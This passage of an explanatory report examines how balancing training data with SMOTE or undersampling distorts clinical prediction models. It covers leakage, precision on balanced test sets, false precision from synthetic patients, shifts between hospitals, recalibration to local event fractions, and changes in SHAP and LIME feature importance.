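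Demircioğlu also tested 15 real datasets from radiomics, which turns medical scans into hundreds of numerical features. Oversampling before cross-validation inflated the AUROC by up to 0.34, compared with at most 0.04 for undersampling. It also made the Brier score look better by up to 0.18, so this mistake can hide the damage that balancing does to predicted risks. Demircioğlu cites 3–10% as the bias found by Vandewiele and colleagues, but that range was their estimate of the gain from correct oversampling. The bias in the studies they rebuilt was several times larger.

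### How often researchers make this error

Intharah and colleagues read in full 110 papers from a random sample of applications in medicine and other fields. In 46 of them, the researchers had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. In 41, the researchers reported resampling only the training data, and in 23 they did not specify. After weighting for the number of papers published in each period, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications make the error of resampling before splitting, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%.

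The error appeared in 38% of the papers published by the end of 2020, 52% of those from the next three years, and 33% of the most recent ones. Intharah and colleagues see no trend in these figures, though more recent papers state the correct order more often. They also searched PubMed for studies that compared the two orders directly, and all eight they found reported inflated results.

Demircioğlu's count for radiomics was lower, with five of 34 papers from 2023 (15%) probably containing the error. The sample is too small to show that the error is really less common in radiomics than in other fields. In one paper Demircioğlu discusses, researchers predicted lung metastases, which 212 of 9,738 thyroid cancer patients had. They resampled the data before training and reported an AUROC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu attributes the gap to bias and considers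 0.85 closer to the truth.

Other medical specialties have the problem too. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) attributes the high accuracy of an earlier migraine model to applying SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, a review of models for appendicitis in children, warns of the same error. It also warns that records from the same child can end up in both the training and test data, even without oversampling.

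Some researchers knowingly apply SMOTE before splitting the data. *Monte Carlo Gradient Boosted Trees for Cancer Staging* (2025) compares SMOTE before and after the split. It lists leakage among the risks of applying SMOTE first, but lists as an advantage that the training and test sets come from the same balanced distribution. Even without leakage, this is a flaw, because patients in a clinic do not come from a balanced distribution.

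### Testing on a balanced set

In a balanced test set of 1,000 patients with the disease and 1,000 without it, a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 800 of the first group and 200 of the second. Its precision is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

If the same model is used in a clinic where 2% of 10,000 patients have the disease, it flags 160 of the 200 patients with the disease and 1,960 of the 9,800 without it. Its precision is therefore 160 out of 2,120, or 7.5%. A doctor going by the published figure would expect one false alarm for every four correct ones, but would get about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

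In general, with event fraction π,

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The formula for precision includes the event fraction because precision is calculated from patients in both outcome groups. Sensitivity and specificity each use only one group, so they stay the same if the test set contains more or fewer patients of the same kind. The next table adds a more cautious model, with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

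| Measure | 80/80 model, balanced test set | 80/80 model, 2% event fraction | 60/95 model, balanced test set | 60/95 model, 2% event fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 7.5% | 92% | 20% |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 78% | 94% |

The 80/80 model has higher F1 and accuracy on the balanced test set, but the 60/95 model scores higher on both at the clinic's event fraction. A balanced test can therefore change which model a team chooses, as well as overstate how good that model is. The 80/80 model's accuracy is 80% in both settings only because its sensitivity and specificity are equal.

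The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the event fraction. A model that ranks patients at random scores about 0.5 on a balanced set and about 0.02 at a 2% event fraction, so a value of 0.6 would be poor on the balanced set but excellent at 2%. The AUROC does not depend on the event fraction, since it compares patients with the event to patients without it, regardless of how many there are of each. Neither does the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which many papers on oversampling report.

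Undersampling before the split can raise a model's F1 score even without leakage, as Blagus and Lusa's results show. On their random data, it left the AUROC at 0.50 but raised the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.50. The model was guessing in both cases, and its F1 score rose only because events made up a larger share of the test folds.

A balanced test set also hides miscalibration. A model trained on balanced data predicts an average risk of about 50%, which is correct for a test set in which half the patients have the event. Its calibration intercept will be close to 0 on that test set but strongly negative in the clinic, where the event is rarer.

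Balancing a test set by random undersampling is harmless if researchers report only sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. Case-control studies of diagnostic tests use a similar design. But methods that choose which patients to delete can distort even these measures. Blagus and Lusa describe a cardiovascular study that grouped event-free patients into three clusters and built a balanced dataset from each. Its accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than with random undersampling. They consider the gain invalid because patients from one cluster resemble each other and are easier to classify.

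SMOTE-ENN, which deletes some records after running SMOTE, can combine all these problems. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that had reported 99% accuracy in detecting heart disease from an American health survey. The original researchers had applied SMOTE-ENN to all 306,939 records, about 8% of them from people with heart disease, and then split the resulting 472,485 records. The table gives the accuracies Eltawil and colleagues found when they applied SMOTE-ENN before the split and after it.

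| Model | Published | Rebuilt, SMOTE-ENN before the split | SMOTE-ENN in training data only | Undersampling in training data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Eltawil and colleagues attribute the fall to leakage, and they are probably right about the nearest-neighbour model. It classified each person by the two most similar records, which works well when near-copies are present. Logistic regression can hardly memorise individual patients, so its fall from 0.85 to 0.68 needs another explanation. If SMOTE first equalised the groups, the cleaning step then deleted roughly 90,000 records whose neighbours mostly had the other outcome, so the faulty test set lacked many of the hardest cases.

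The table also doesn't show how good the corrected models are. Predicting that nobody has heart disease would be about 92% accurate on the natural test set, which is higher than the accuracy of any corrected model.

### Artificial patients as evidence

A confidence interval shows how much a result could change with a different sample of patients, and it narrows as the sample grows. Software counts the 9,900 heart attack records in the balanced data as 9,900 independent people. But Blagus and Lusa showed in their earlier work on SMOTE that artificial patients are strongly correlated with the real patients they come from and with one another, so the records are not independent.

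Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example in *Development of a Risk Prediction Model for Arteriovenous Fistula Restenosis* because they published the regression before and after SMOTE. They studied dialysis patients whose narrowed access vessel had been widened with a balloon, and predicted whether it would narrow again within a year. In the training set, the vessel narrowed again in 30 patients and did not in 131. SMOTE added 90 artificial patients to the group of 30.

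| Feature | Coefficient, real patients | Standard error | p-value | Coefficient after SMOTE | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serum albumin | −0.127 | 0.077 | 0.098 | −0.126 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| Low blood pressure during dialysis | 1.579 | 1.027 | 0.124 | 2.270 | 0.763 | 0.003 |

The albumin coefficient hardly changed, but its standard error fell by 30%, and a feature that had not been statistically significant became so. This fall is about what one would expect from the sample sizes. The rule for weak predictors that shows how much precision is lost by undersampling also shows that increasing the smaller group from 30 to 120 patients, with 131 in the other group, would reduce the standard error by 38%. But the study still had only 30 real patients whose vessel narrowed again.

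Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SMOTE creates no independent clinical information, and they describe the two newly significant features as exploratory. Readers of such a table could easily mistake those features for established risk factors.

Oversampling the test data also makes scores look more precise than they are. If a model with an AUROC of 0.87 is tested on 20 real heart attack patients and 1,980 others, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.10. If SMOTE expands the 20 heart attack cases to 1,980, the same formula gives about ±0.01. The intervals published by Welvaars and colleagues narrowed similarly, from 0.69–0.79 around the original score of 0.74 to 0.92–0.94 around the score of 0.93 after resampling.

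The problem extends to synthetic data in general. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023) treated synthetic records as real and tested whether their average age differed from the true value. At the usual 5% significance level, the tests gave false alarms more than 5% of the time. A larger, corrected standard error fixed this for data from statistical generators but not from deep-learning generators.

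Random undersampling does not create false precision, because every remaining record is a real person and the standard errors grow as it removes patients. After oversampling, a modeller can get a realistic confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the real patients and running the whole procedure, including SMOTE, on each sample. The spread of the results then reflects the 100 people who had heart attacks, regardless of how many artificial patients are added.

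## Can balancing hide a difference between the training data and real patients?

Testing a model on real patients in their natural proportions measures its performance at the hospital that supplied them. If other hospitals adopt the model, or the same hospital uses it for years, the new patients may differ from those in the training data, which is called a distribution shift. Balancing deliberately introduces a shift by changing the real event fraction to 50%. It can also hide an existing shift between two hospitals, and sometimes it creates one.

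### Three kinds of shift

Family doctors and cardiac emergency units both see people with chest pain, but a much larger share of the emergency patients are having a heart attack. If heart attacks produce the same symptoms and electrocardiograms in both places, and so do the harmless causes of chest pain, then only the event fraction differs. Researchers call this label shift.

The training data and real patients can instead differ in patient mix. A diabetes clinic sees a higher proportion of people with diabetes than a general practice does, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event in either place. In that case, the clinic's event fraction is higher only because it has more high-risk patients, and a model that gives correct risks in the general practice will also give correct risks in the clinic.

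The link between features and outcome can also change. If a hospital introduces a drug that halves deaths after a heart attack, patients still arrive with the same ages and blood pressures, but a model trained on earlier patients will predict about twice their actual risk of death.

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), van Amsterdam argues that the shift to expect depends partly on whether the outcome causes the features or the features cause the outcome. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If the share of people with the disease varies from place to place but its symptoms stay the same, the AUROC stays the same but calibration does not. In prognosis, features such as age help cause a later event. If the mix of ages varies but the risk at each age stays the same, calibration holds but the AUROC changes.

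Van Amsterdam tested half of this theory on 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models (tests on patients from outside the original study). The change in AUROC between the original study and the validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). The diagnostic results come from only 16 validations of 11 models, and the data did not include calibration.

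### Two hospitals, one balanced model

In a hypothetical example, 2% of patients at hospital A have the disease, compared with 8% at hospital B. Patients with the disease have similar characteristics at both hospitals, and so do patients without it. Each hospital undersamples its own data until the two groups are the same size, then fits a model.

Balancing multiplies the predicted odds by 49 at hospital A and by 11.5 at hospital B, so the factor is 4.26 times as large at A. For any given set of measurements, the true odds are 4.26 times as high at B. These differences cancel, and the hospitals end up with the same model apart from sampling noise.

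| Output of the balanced model | True risk at hospital A | True risk at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 8% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 26% |
| 95% | 28% | 62% |

A doctor who moves from A to B and keeps treating every patient with an output above 80% unknowingly raises the treatment threshold from an actual risk of 7.5% to 26%.

If the hospitals had fitted logistic regressions to their original data, the coefficients would have matched and the intercepts would have differed by log 4.26, or about 1.45. Anyone comparing the two models would have seen that the disease is more common at B. Balancing removes that evidence from the models, though not from the hospitals' records, so a paper on a balanced model should always state the original event fraction.

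The same thing can happen inside a single dataset. If a team merges the two hospitals' records before balancing them, every patient's odds rise by the same factor, and the model can still learn that B's patients have a higher risk. If the team balances each hospital's records separately before merging, a patient's hospital no longer predicts anything.

Now suppose that hospital B's event fraction is higher only because its patients are older, and a patient with given measurements has a 5% risk at either hospital. Models fitted to the original data would both give 5%. Balancing creates a difference between them: hospital A's model now gives this patient 72% and hospital B's gives 38%.

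### Kinds of case that the first hospital lacked

Suppose every heart attack patient at the development hospital was between 50 and 80. Another hospital also treats people in their thirties whose heart attacks have other causes, such as cocaine use. SMOTE only interpolates between the development hospital's heart attack patients, so none of its artificial patients will be 35, however many the modeller generates.

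The original data lacked these patients too, so SMOTE has not made the coverage worse. But 9,900 records with the event look like much better coverage than 100, and SMOTE can also fill gaps that ought to stay visible. If four young patients are far from the rest of the minority class, who are older, only three of each patient's five nearest neighbours are in the young group. About two of every five artificial patients made from them will therefore lie between the young and older patients. The data then include middle-aged patients with the event whom the hospital never saw. A safety check that flags new patients far from any training record would not flag a real patient in that gap.

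### Drift that is harder to notice

A hospital can watch for drift, a gradual shift after a model goes into use, by comparing the number of events the model predicts with the number that occur. For a well-calibrated model the ratio is about 1, and a lasting departure from 1 is a warning. A model trained on balanced data and not recalibrated lacks this reference point, because its ratio is usually not near 1 even without drift.

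Suppose 800 patients have a true risk of 1% and 100 have a true risk of 10%, so the event fraction is 2%. A model fitted perfectly to balanced data would give the two groups risks of 33% and 84%. The table shows what the hospital would see if the two groups became equal in size, or if every patient's risk doubled.

| Situation | Observed event rate | Ratio of predicted to observed events, calibrated model | Same ratio, balanced model |
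|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 1.0 | 19 |
| Mix changes to half high-risk | 5.5% | 1.0 | 11 |
| Every patient's risk doubles | 4% | 0.5 | 10 |

With the calibrated model, the ratio stays at 1.0 when only the patient mix has changed and drops to 0.5 when the link between features and outcome has changed. With the balanced model, the two situations look almost the same, and both look like an improvement because the predictions have moved closer to the observed rate. Van Amsterdam makes the general point that a miscalibrated model's average calibration usually changes with the patient mix, even when the link does not.

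A team could still detect the difference with the calibration intercept. If the model is otherwise perfect, its intercept starts at −3.9, stays there when the mix changes, and rises to about −3.1 when every risk doubles. But the team would have to know that −3.9 was the normal value, and recalibrating the model before use is easier.

### What happened at other hospitals

Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed external comparison, in *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*. They modelled which stroke patients reached hospital more than 4.5 hours after symptoms began, training on 1,377 patients at one hospital in Kashgar, China, and testing on 1,015 at another.

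Most patients in these data were delayed, 80.9% at the first hospital and 83.2% at the second. SMOTE therefore created about 850 artificial patients who arrived on time from 263 real ones, and the predicted risks of delay were too low. These results are for logistic regression at the second hospital.

| Measure | With SMOTE | Without SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.774 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.122 |
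| Calibration-in-the-large (average error on the log-odds scale; 0 is ideal) | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Calibration intercept, reported alongside the slope | 1.38 | 0.10 |
| Calibration slope | 0.79 | 1.20 |

The SMOTE model's probabilities were less accurate than giving every patient the second hospital's average risk, which would have had a Brier score of 0.140. Leakage cannot explain this, because Zeng and colleagues used SMOTE only inside the training folds. Recalibrating the SMOTE model on outcomes from the second hospital lowered its Brier score to 0.123, about the same as the plain model's score without any local data.

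Zeng and colleagues trained eight algorithms on two sets of features, with and without SMOTE, which gives 16 comparisons. Models trained without SMOTE had a better Brier score in 13 of them and a higher AUROC in 11. SMOTE raised AUROC in the other five, and four of those involved support vector machines or neural networks, the algorithms that also improved with undersampling in the urology study.

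In one exception, logistic regression with all 36 features had a slightly better Brier score with SMOTE (0.125) than without (0.130). At the 50% threshold, the SMOTE model identified 96% of the delayed patients, compared with 73% for the version with fewer features, so something had pushed its predicted risks back up. A difference in record-keeping may be responsible. The first hospital had recorded the education level of only 16 patients, while the second had recorded it for 97%. If education was among the 36 features, the model estimated its coefficients from those 16 people but applied them to nearly everyone at the second hospital. The coefficients would have shifted almost every prediction in the same direction, and could have offset the error from SMOTE by chance.

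Two other studies from 2026 tested models on external patients, with and without balancing. *Establishment and validation of a machine learning-based predictive model for in-hospital mortality* predicted deaths among heart attack patients with diabetes. *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC* predicted whether early lung cancer would return after surgery.

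| Outcome and algorithm | Balancing method | External AUROC, original proportions | External AUROC, balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after heart attack, XGBoost | SMOTE | 0.846 | 0.845 |
| Lung cancer recurrence, random forest | Undersampling | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The lung cancer result is the most favourable to balancing. At the same sensitivity of 76%, the undersampled model also had a higher specificity (60% against 36%). But its AUROC has a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.83, so a difference of 0.03 means little. The external group may have had 25 patients with a recurrence and 25 without, because the sensitivities and specificities are all multiples of 4% and the interval is as wide as one would expect from those numbers. If so, half its patients had a recurrence, compared with 7% in the development data, and the results could not show whether the predicted risks were right for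 ordinary patients.

The hypoglycaemia model that Xu and colleagues trained with SMOTE still performed well at a second hospital. Its AUROC was 0.848 and its Brier score was 0.113, compared with 0.135 for giving everyone the average risk. But this was an easy test because the hospitals were similar. Their event fractions were 14.9% and 16.1%, and none of the 28 candidate features differed significantly between them. Van Amsterdam argues that when both the AUROC and calibration stay the same, the two settings were probably too alike to test the model. The second hospital also had only 27 events, and Xu and colleagues compared training with and without SMOTE only at the first.

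Balancing the external patients defeats the purpose of external validation. *Association between accelerometer-measured physical activity volume and sleep duration in older adults* balanced an external group in which 8% of people had poor sleep duration. The AUROC was 0.707 after Borderline-SMOTE and 0.754 after SMOTE-ENN. The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the artificial records and deletions in the test data. Neither figure measures how well the model performs on the real people in the external group.

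### Datasets that arrive balanced

Sometimes a dataset has already been balanced before the modeller receives it. Baselight's *Diabetes Health Indicators Dataset*, a copy of a public dataset built from a 2015 American health survey, includes a full file of 253,680 responses and a smaller file of 70,692, in which exactly half the people have diabetes or prediabetes. If the smaller file kept everyone with either condition, they made up about 14% of the full file, and a model trained on the smaller file would give predicted odds about six times too high. A modeller with both files can correct this, but one with only the balanced file may not know that it needs correcting.

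Some public health datasets do not describe real patients. Netayawijit, Chansanam and Sorn-In (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction*, used 1,500 records from a 100,000-record dataset on Kaggle, a website for sharing data. They describe the dataset as synthetic or derivative and present their work as a proof of concept. They applied SMOTE correctly, inside the training folds, so their model learned partly from artificial patients made from records that were already artificial. It reached an AUROC of 0.998, which may only show that a random forest can recover the rules used to generate the data. The reported figures also conflict, because an accuracy of 96.9% cannot be lower than both the sensitivity (99.5%) and the specificity (97.3%).

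In other cases, it is unclear whether the patients were real. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two popular Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, and could not verify that either was authentic. Neither came with any account of when, where, why or how the data were collected. They found 125 studies that had built prediction models on these datasets. Three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. According to QUT (2026), the Queensland university where the study's leaders work, journals have retracted seven articles that used the datasets. The news site ThePrint calls one of the two datasets the "diabetes prediction dataset". Netayawijit and colleagues used a dataset with the same name, so it may be the same one.

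When the source population is unknown, modellers have no true event fraction to restore, so they cannot use the recalibration methods that work for a hospital's own balanced data. They also cannot judge which kinds of shift separate the records from the patients in a clinic.

### Adjusting to the local event fraction

The two-hospital example can also serve as an argument for balancing. Its output measures how strongly a patient resembles people with the disease, regardless of how common the disease is. If only the event fraction differs between hospitals, each can combine that output with its own event fraction:

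true odds = balanced odds × local event fraction / (1 − local event fraction)

This is the formula for undoing undersampling, with the local event fraction in place of the original one. It converts the shared model's output of 80% to the true risks, 7.5% at hospital A and 26% at hospital B. About 700 patients with known outcomes are enough to estimate a local event fraction of 8% to within two percentage points.

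A hospital may not know its event fraction if it has just begun to test for a disease. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from new patients whose outcomes are unknown:

1. Take the event fraction in the training data as a first guess.
2. Adjust every new patient's predicted risk to that guess.
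3. Average the adjusted risks, and use the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a test is positive in 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. A balanced model using only this test predicts a risk of 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one. Among 1,000 patients at hospital B, 80 have the disease, and the test is positive in 64 of them and in 184 of the others. The average predicted risk for these patients is 35%. If we use that average as the hospital's disease rate, recalculate each patient's risk and keep repeating this, the average falls to 26%, 20% and 17%, and eventually settles at the true rate of 8%, without anyone having checked who has the disease.

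Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on three medical datasets, using 50 patients from each outcome group. They then tested the networks on groups in which 20% of patients had the event.

| Dataset | Estimated event fraction | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after adjustment | Accuracy using the true fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
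| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The estimated fractions are good for such small training sets. The accuracies are less impressive, since predicting that nobody has the disease would have been 80% accurate. The estimates may also be too rough for rare outcomes. In simulations with a true event fraction of 10%, the lowest that Saerens and colleagues tested, the method estimated 14.7% on average, which would raise a predicted risk of 31% to 41%. They also found that adjusting when the fraction has not changed can slightly reduce accuracy, and they suggested a statistical test to decide whether to adjust.

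The procedure needs good probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that it is guaranteed to find the true fraction only if the model is perfectly calibrated to its training proportions, and that later work rarely mentions the need for a reasonably accurate model. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) combines the procedure with recalibration, but warns against temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by the same number. On one image dataset, temperature scaling left the average prediction different from the true class proportions. SMOTE is also a poor starting point because it distorts the probabilities even within the balanced data.

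The method doesn't require balancing. Hospital B could take an ordinary, well-calibrated model from hospital A, multiply its odds by 4.26, and get the same result without discarding any of A's records. Saerens and colleagues designed the procedure for data that were already unrepresentative, such as case-control studies. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis in which Xia and Klusowski treat imbalanced classification as a label shift problem and identify conditions under which oversampling does harm.

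### When the cases do not look alike

Local adjustment assumes that patients with the disease look the same everywhere, as do patients without it. Saerens and colleagues made this true in their medical tests by deleting patients from one outcome group to change the event fraction. Real hospitals rarely differ only in their event fraction. Van Amsterdam notes that diagnostic tests often have a different sensitivity and specificity where a disease is more common, which is called the spectrum effect. One reason is that specialist hospitals tend to receive more advanced cases.

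The assumption is least plausible in prognosis, and many balanced models are prognostic. Suppose again that B's event fraction is higher only because its patients are older. Hospital A's calibrated model is already correct at B, but multiplying its odds by 4.26 would raise a correct prediction of 5% to 18%.

Estimating the event fraction without outcomes is even riskier. In the example with the diagnostic test, suppose hospital B's patients without the disease are older, and the test is falsely positive in 30% of them instead of 20%. The procedure would attribute the extra positive results to disease and estimate an event fraction of 23%, nearly three times the true 8%.

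*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial solution, which is to divide each outcome group into subgroups and estimate how common each one is among the new patients. A hospital that sees more strokes from bleeding and fewer from clots could then adjust for the change in stroke types as well as for the total number of strokes. This assumes that each subgroup looks the same everywhere and that the training data contained all of them.

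Hospital B can use a few hundred local outcomes to check whether only the event fraction differs from hospital A. If so, a calibrated model from hospital A should have the same AUROC at hospital B and a calibration intercept of about 1.45. An intercept near 0 with a different AUROC would suggest that the patient mix differs, and hospital B should then not adjust the predicted risks.

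## Why can balancing change which features an explanation reports as important?

Doctors who use a risk model often want to know which measurements produced a prediction, and many papers report a ranked list of features for this purpose. Balancing the training data can reorder that list, even when it hardly changes how the model ranks patients. The reasons depend on how each explanation method calculates importance.

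### Four explanation methods

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. The SHAP value of feature i is

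φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

d is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. To calculate v(S), the software fixes the features in S at the patient's values, fills in the others from a set of reference patients called the background data, and averages the predictions. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

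Suppose a logistic regression for the 10,000 patients in the running example uses two unrelated yes/no features. One patient in 20 has had a heart attack before, which multiplies the odds of the event by 10. Half of the patients are men, and being male multiplies the odds by 1.5. The risk is 0.56% for women and 0.84% for men without a previous heart attack, and 5.37% for women and 7.84% for men with one. The average risk is 1.00%.

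The explanation of the 7.84% prediction starts from the average prediction, 1.00%, and adds the features one at a time. Adding the previous heart attack first raises the prediction to 6.60%, and adding sex then raises it to 7.84%. In the other order, sex raises it to 1.19%, and the previous heart attack raises it to 7.84%. Averaging the two orders gives 6.12 percentage points to the previous heart attack and 0.72 to sex. These contributions and the 1.00% average add up to the prediction.

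Papers usually rank features by global SHAP importance, which is the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many patients, ignoring the sign.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around one patient. It generates many altered versions z of the patient, obtains the original model's prediction f(z) for each, and finds the simple model g that minimises

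sum over z of [closeness of z to the patient × (f(z) − g(z))²] + a penalty for complexity

The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation. For a classifier, f(z) is normally a predicted probability.

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the method. To find the curve's value at age 70, the software sets every patient's age to 70, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the predictions. It then does the same for other ages.

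Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled among patients, which breaks the feature's link with the outcome. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error.

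### The scale of the prediction

In a logistic regression, a small increase in a feature with coefficient β changes a patient's risk p by about

β × p(1 − p) per unit

Balancing data with a 1% event fraction moves a patient with a 1% risk to 50%. This raises the factor p(1 − p) from 0.0099 to 0.25, so each coefficient can stay the same while its effect on this patient's predicted risk becomes about 25 times as large.

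Balancing can change the ranking of features because it does not increase the factor by the same proportion for every patient. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, it raises the predicted risk to 92% and slightly lowers the factor, from 0.09 to 0.076. Features that separate low-risk patients from one another therefore gain importance relative to features that identify the few at high risk.

In the two-feature example, this is enough to reverse the features' order of importance. The table gives global SHAP importance for the original model and for a model with the same coefficients but 99 times the odds. Both risk rows use the same 10,000 patients as background data and as the patients to explain.

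| Output explained | Previous heart attack | Male sex |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, either model | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Risk, original model | 0.56 points | 0.19 points |
| Risk, balanced model | 4.40 points | 4.75 points |

The patients and the coefficients are the same in both models. Among women, a previous heart attack adds 4.8 points to the risk in the original model and 49 points in the balanced one, about ten times as much. Among people without a previous heart attack, being male adds 0.28 points in the original model and 9.8 in the balanced one, about 35 times as much.

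The reversal depends on combining a rare, strong feature with a common, weak one. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases with two normally distributed features, one twice as important as the other on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the ratio barely changed, from 2.19 when the average log-odds was 0 to 2.18 when it was 1, though this shift was much smaller than the 4.6 that balancing adds at a 1% event fraction. Even so, the two scales gave different top features for 3.5% of individual cases when the average log-odds was 0 and 5.5% when it was 1.

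Explaining the log-odds avoids the problem. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as

φ = β × (patient's value − background average)

The intercept does not appear in this formula. If balancing only adds 4.6 to everyone's log-odds, the average prediction also rises by 4.6 and every SHAP value stays the same.

By default, the SHAP package's tree explainer uses log-odds for XGBoost classifiers and probabilities for scikit-learn random forests, according to the package's documentation. A team that uses the default for both models is comparing importance on two different scales, and balancing will affect the forest's ranking in a way it does not affect the XGBoost ranking.

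*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a similar distortion near the ends of the probability scale. Removing one of two overlapping pieces of evidence can cut the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both pieces look unimportant. The paper suggests explaining log-odds instead, a standard option in the model-agnostic version of SHAP. The researchers also clip extreme values. A random forest would need this step because it can predict a risk of exactly 0, whose log-odds are infinite.

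Log-odds are harder for doctors to interpret than risks, and Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people will use. A modeller with a balanced model can address both points by recalibrating it and explaining the recalibrated risks. For a well-specified logistic regression trained on randomly undersampled data, this would restore the middle row of the table, apart from sampling noise.

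LIME depends on scale in the same way. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, built lung cancer models from British general practice records, in which 0.6% of people had the disease. For one patient with lung cancer, LIME gave age a coefficient of 0.15 when XGBoost had trained on balanced data and 0.01 when it had trained on data with the original proportions. Rai and colleagues argue that with imbalanced data, most predictions around the patient are 0, so LIME's simple model describes the majority class instead of the patient.

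The predictions are small probabilities, but the differences between them still carry information. If every prediction were 42 times smaller, a line fitted to them would have coefficients 42 times smaller, ranked in the same order. Since p(1 − p) is about 42 times smaller at a risk of 0.6% than at 50%, scale alone could account for a 15-fold difference in the coefficient, but not for every change in the order of the features.

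Balancing also changes the shape of partial dependence curves on the probability scale. If the odds of a heart attack are eight times as high at 80 as at 50, a model might predict a risk of 0.5% at 50 and 3.9% at 80. After balancing, the same coefficient gives 33% and 80%. Age looks far more important on the second curve, although the odds ratio is the same.

Permutation importance depends on the error measure. Adding a constant to every patient's log-odds doesn't change it if modellers use the AUROC. But if they use accuracy at the 50% threshold, every feature can look nearly irrelevant. The example model that flags eight of the 10,000 patients at that threshold makes 98 errors, and shuffling all its features at once would raise that to only about 108.

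### The background data

A SHAP value measures how a feature moves a patient's prediction relative to the background data, so balancing that data can change the value even when the model stays the same. Suppose heart attack patients are 70 years old on average, everyone else is 58, and age has a coefficient of 0.07 per year. The average age is 58.1 in the original data and 64 in the balanced data. A 62-year-old's SHAP value for age is then +0.27 with the original background and −0.14 with the balanced one, so age appears to raise this patient's risk in one explanation and lower it in the other.

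Balancing can also change the ranking of features, even on the log-odds scale. It shifts the background average most for features that differ most between the outcome groups. If a normally distributed feature differs by one standard deviation between the groups, its values lie further from the new average, and its global importance rises by about 12%. A feature with the same average in both groups does not gain importance. This modest effect could reorder features whose importance was already similar.

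Analysts sometimes change the background on purpose. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a neural network's prediction of death within 15 years for a 74-year-old man. Compared with the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of his risk. Compared with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. An explanation with a balanced background shows why a patient's prediction differs from the average in a population where half the people have the event, and few doctors would ask that about a rare outcome.

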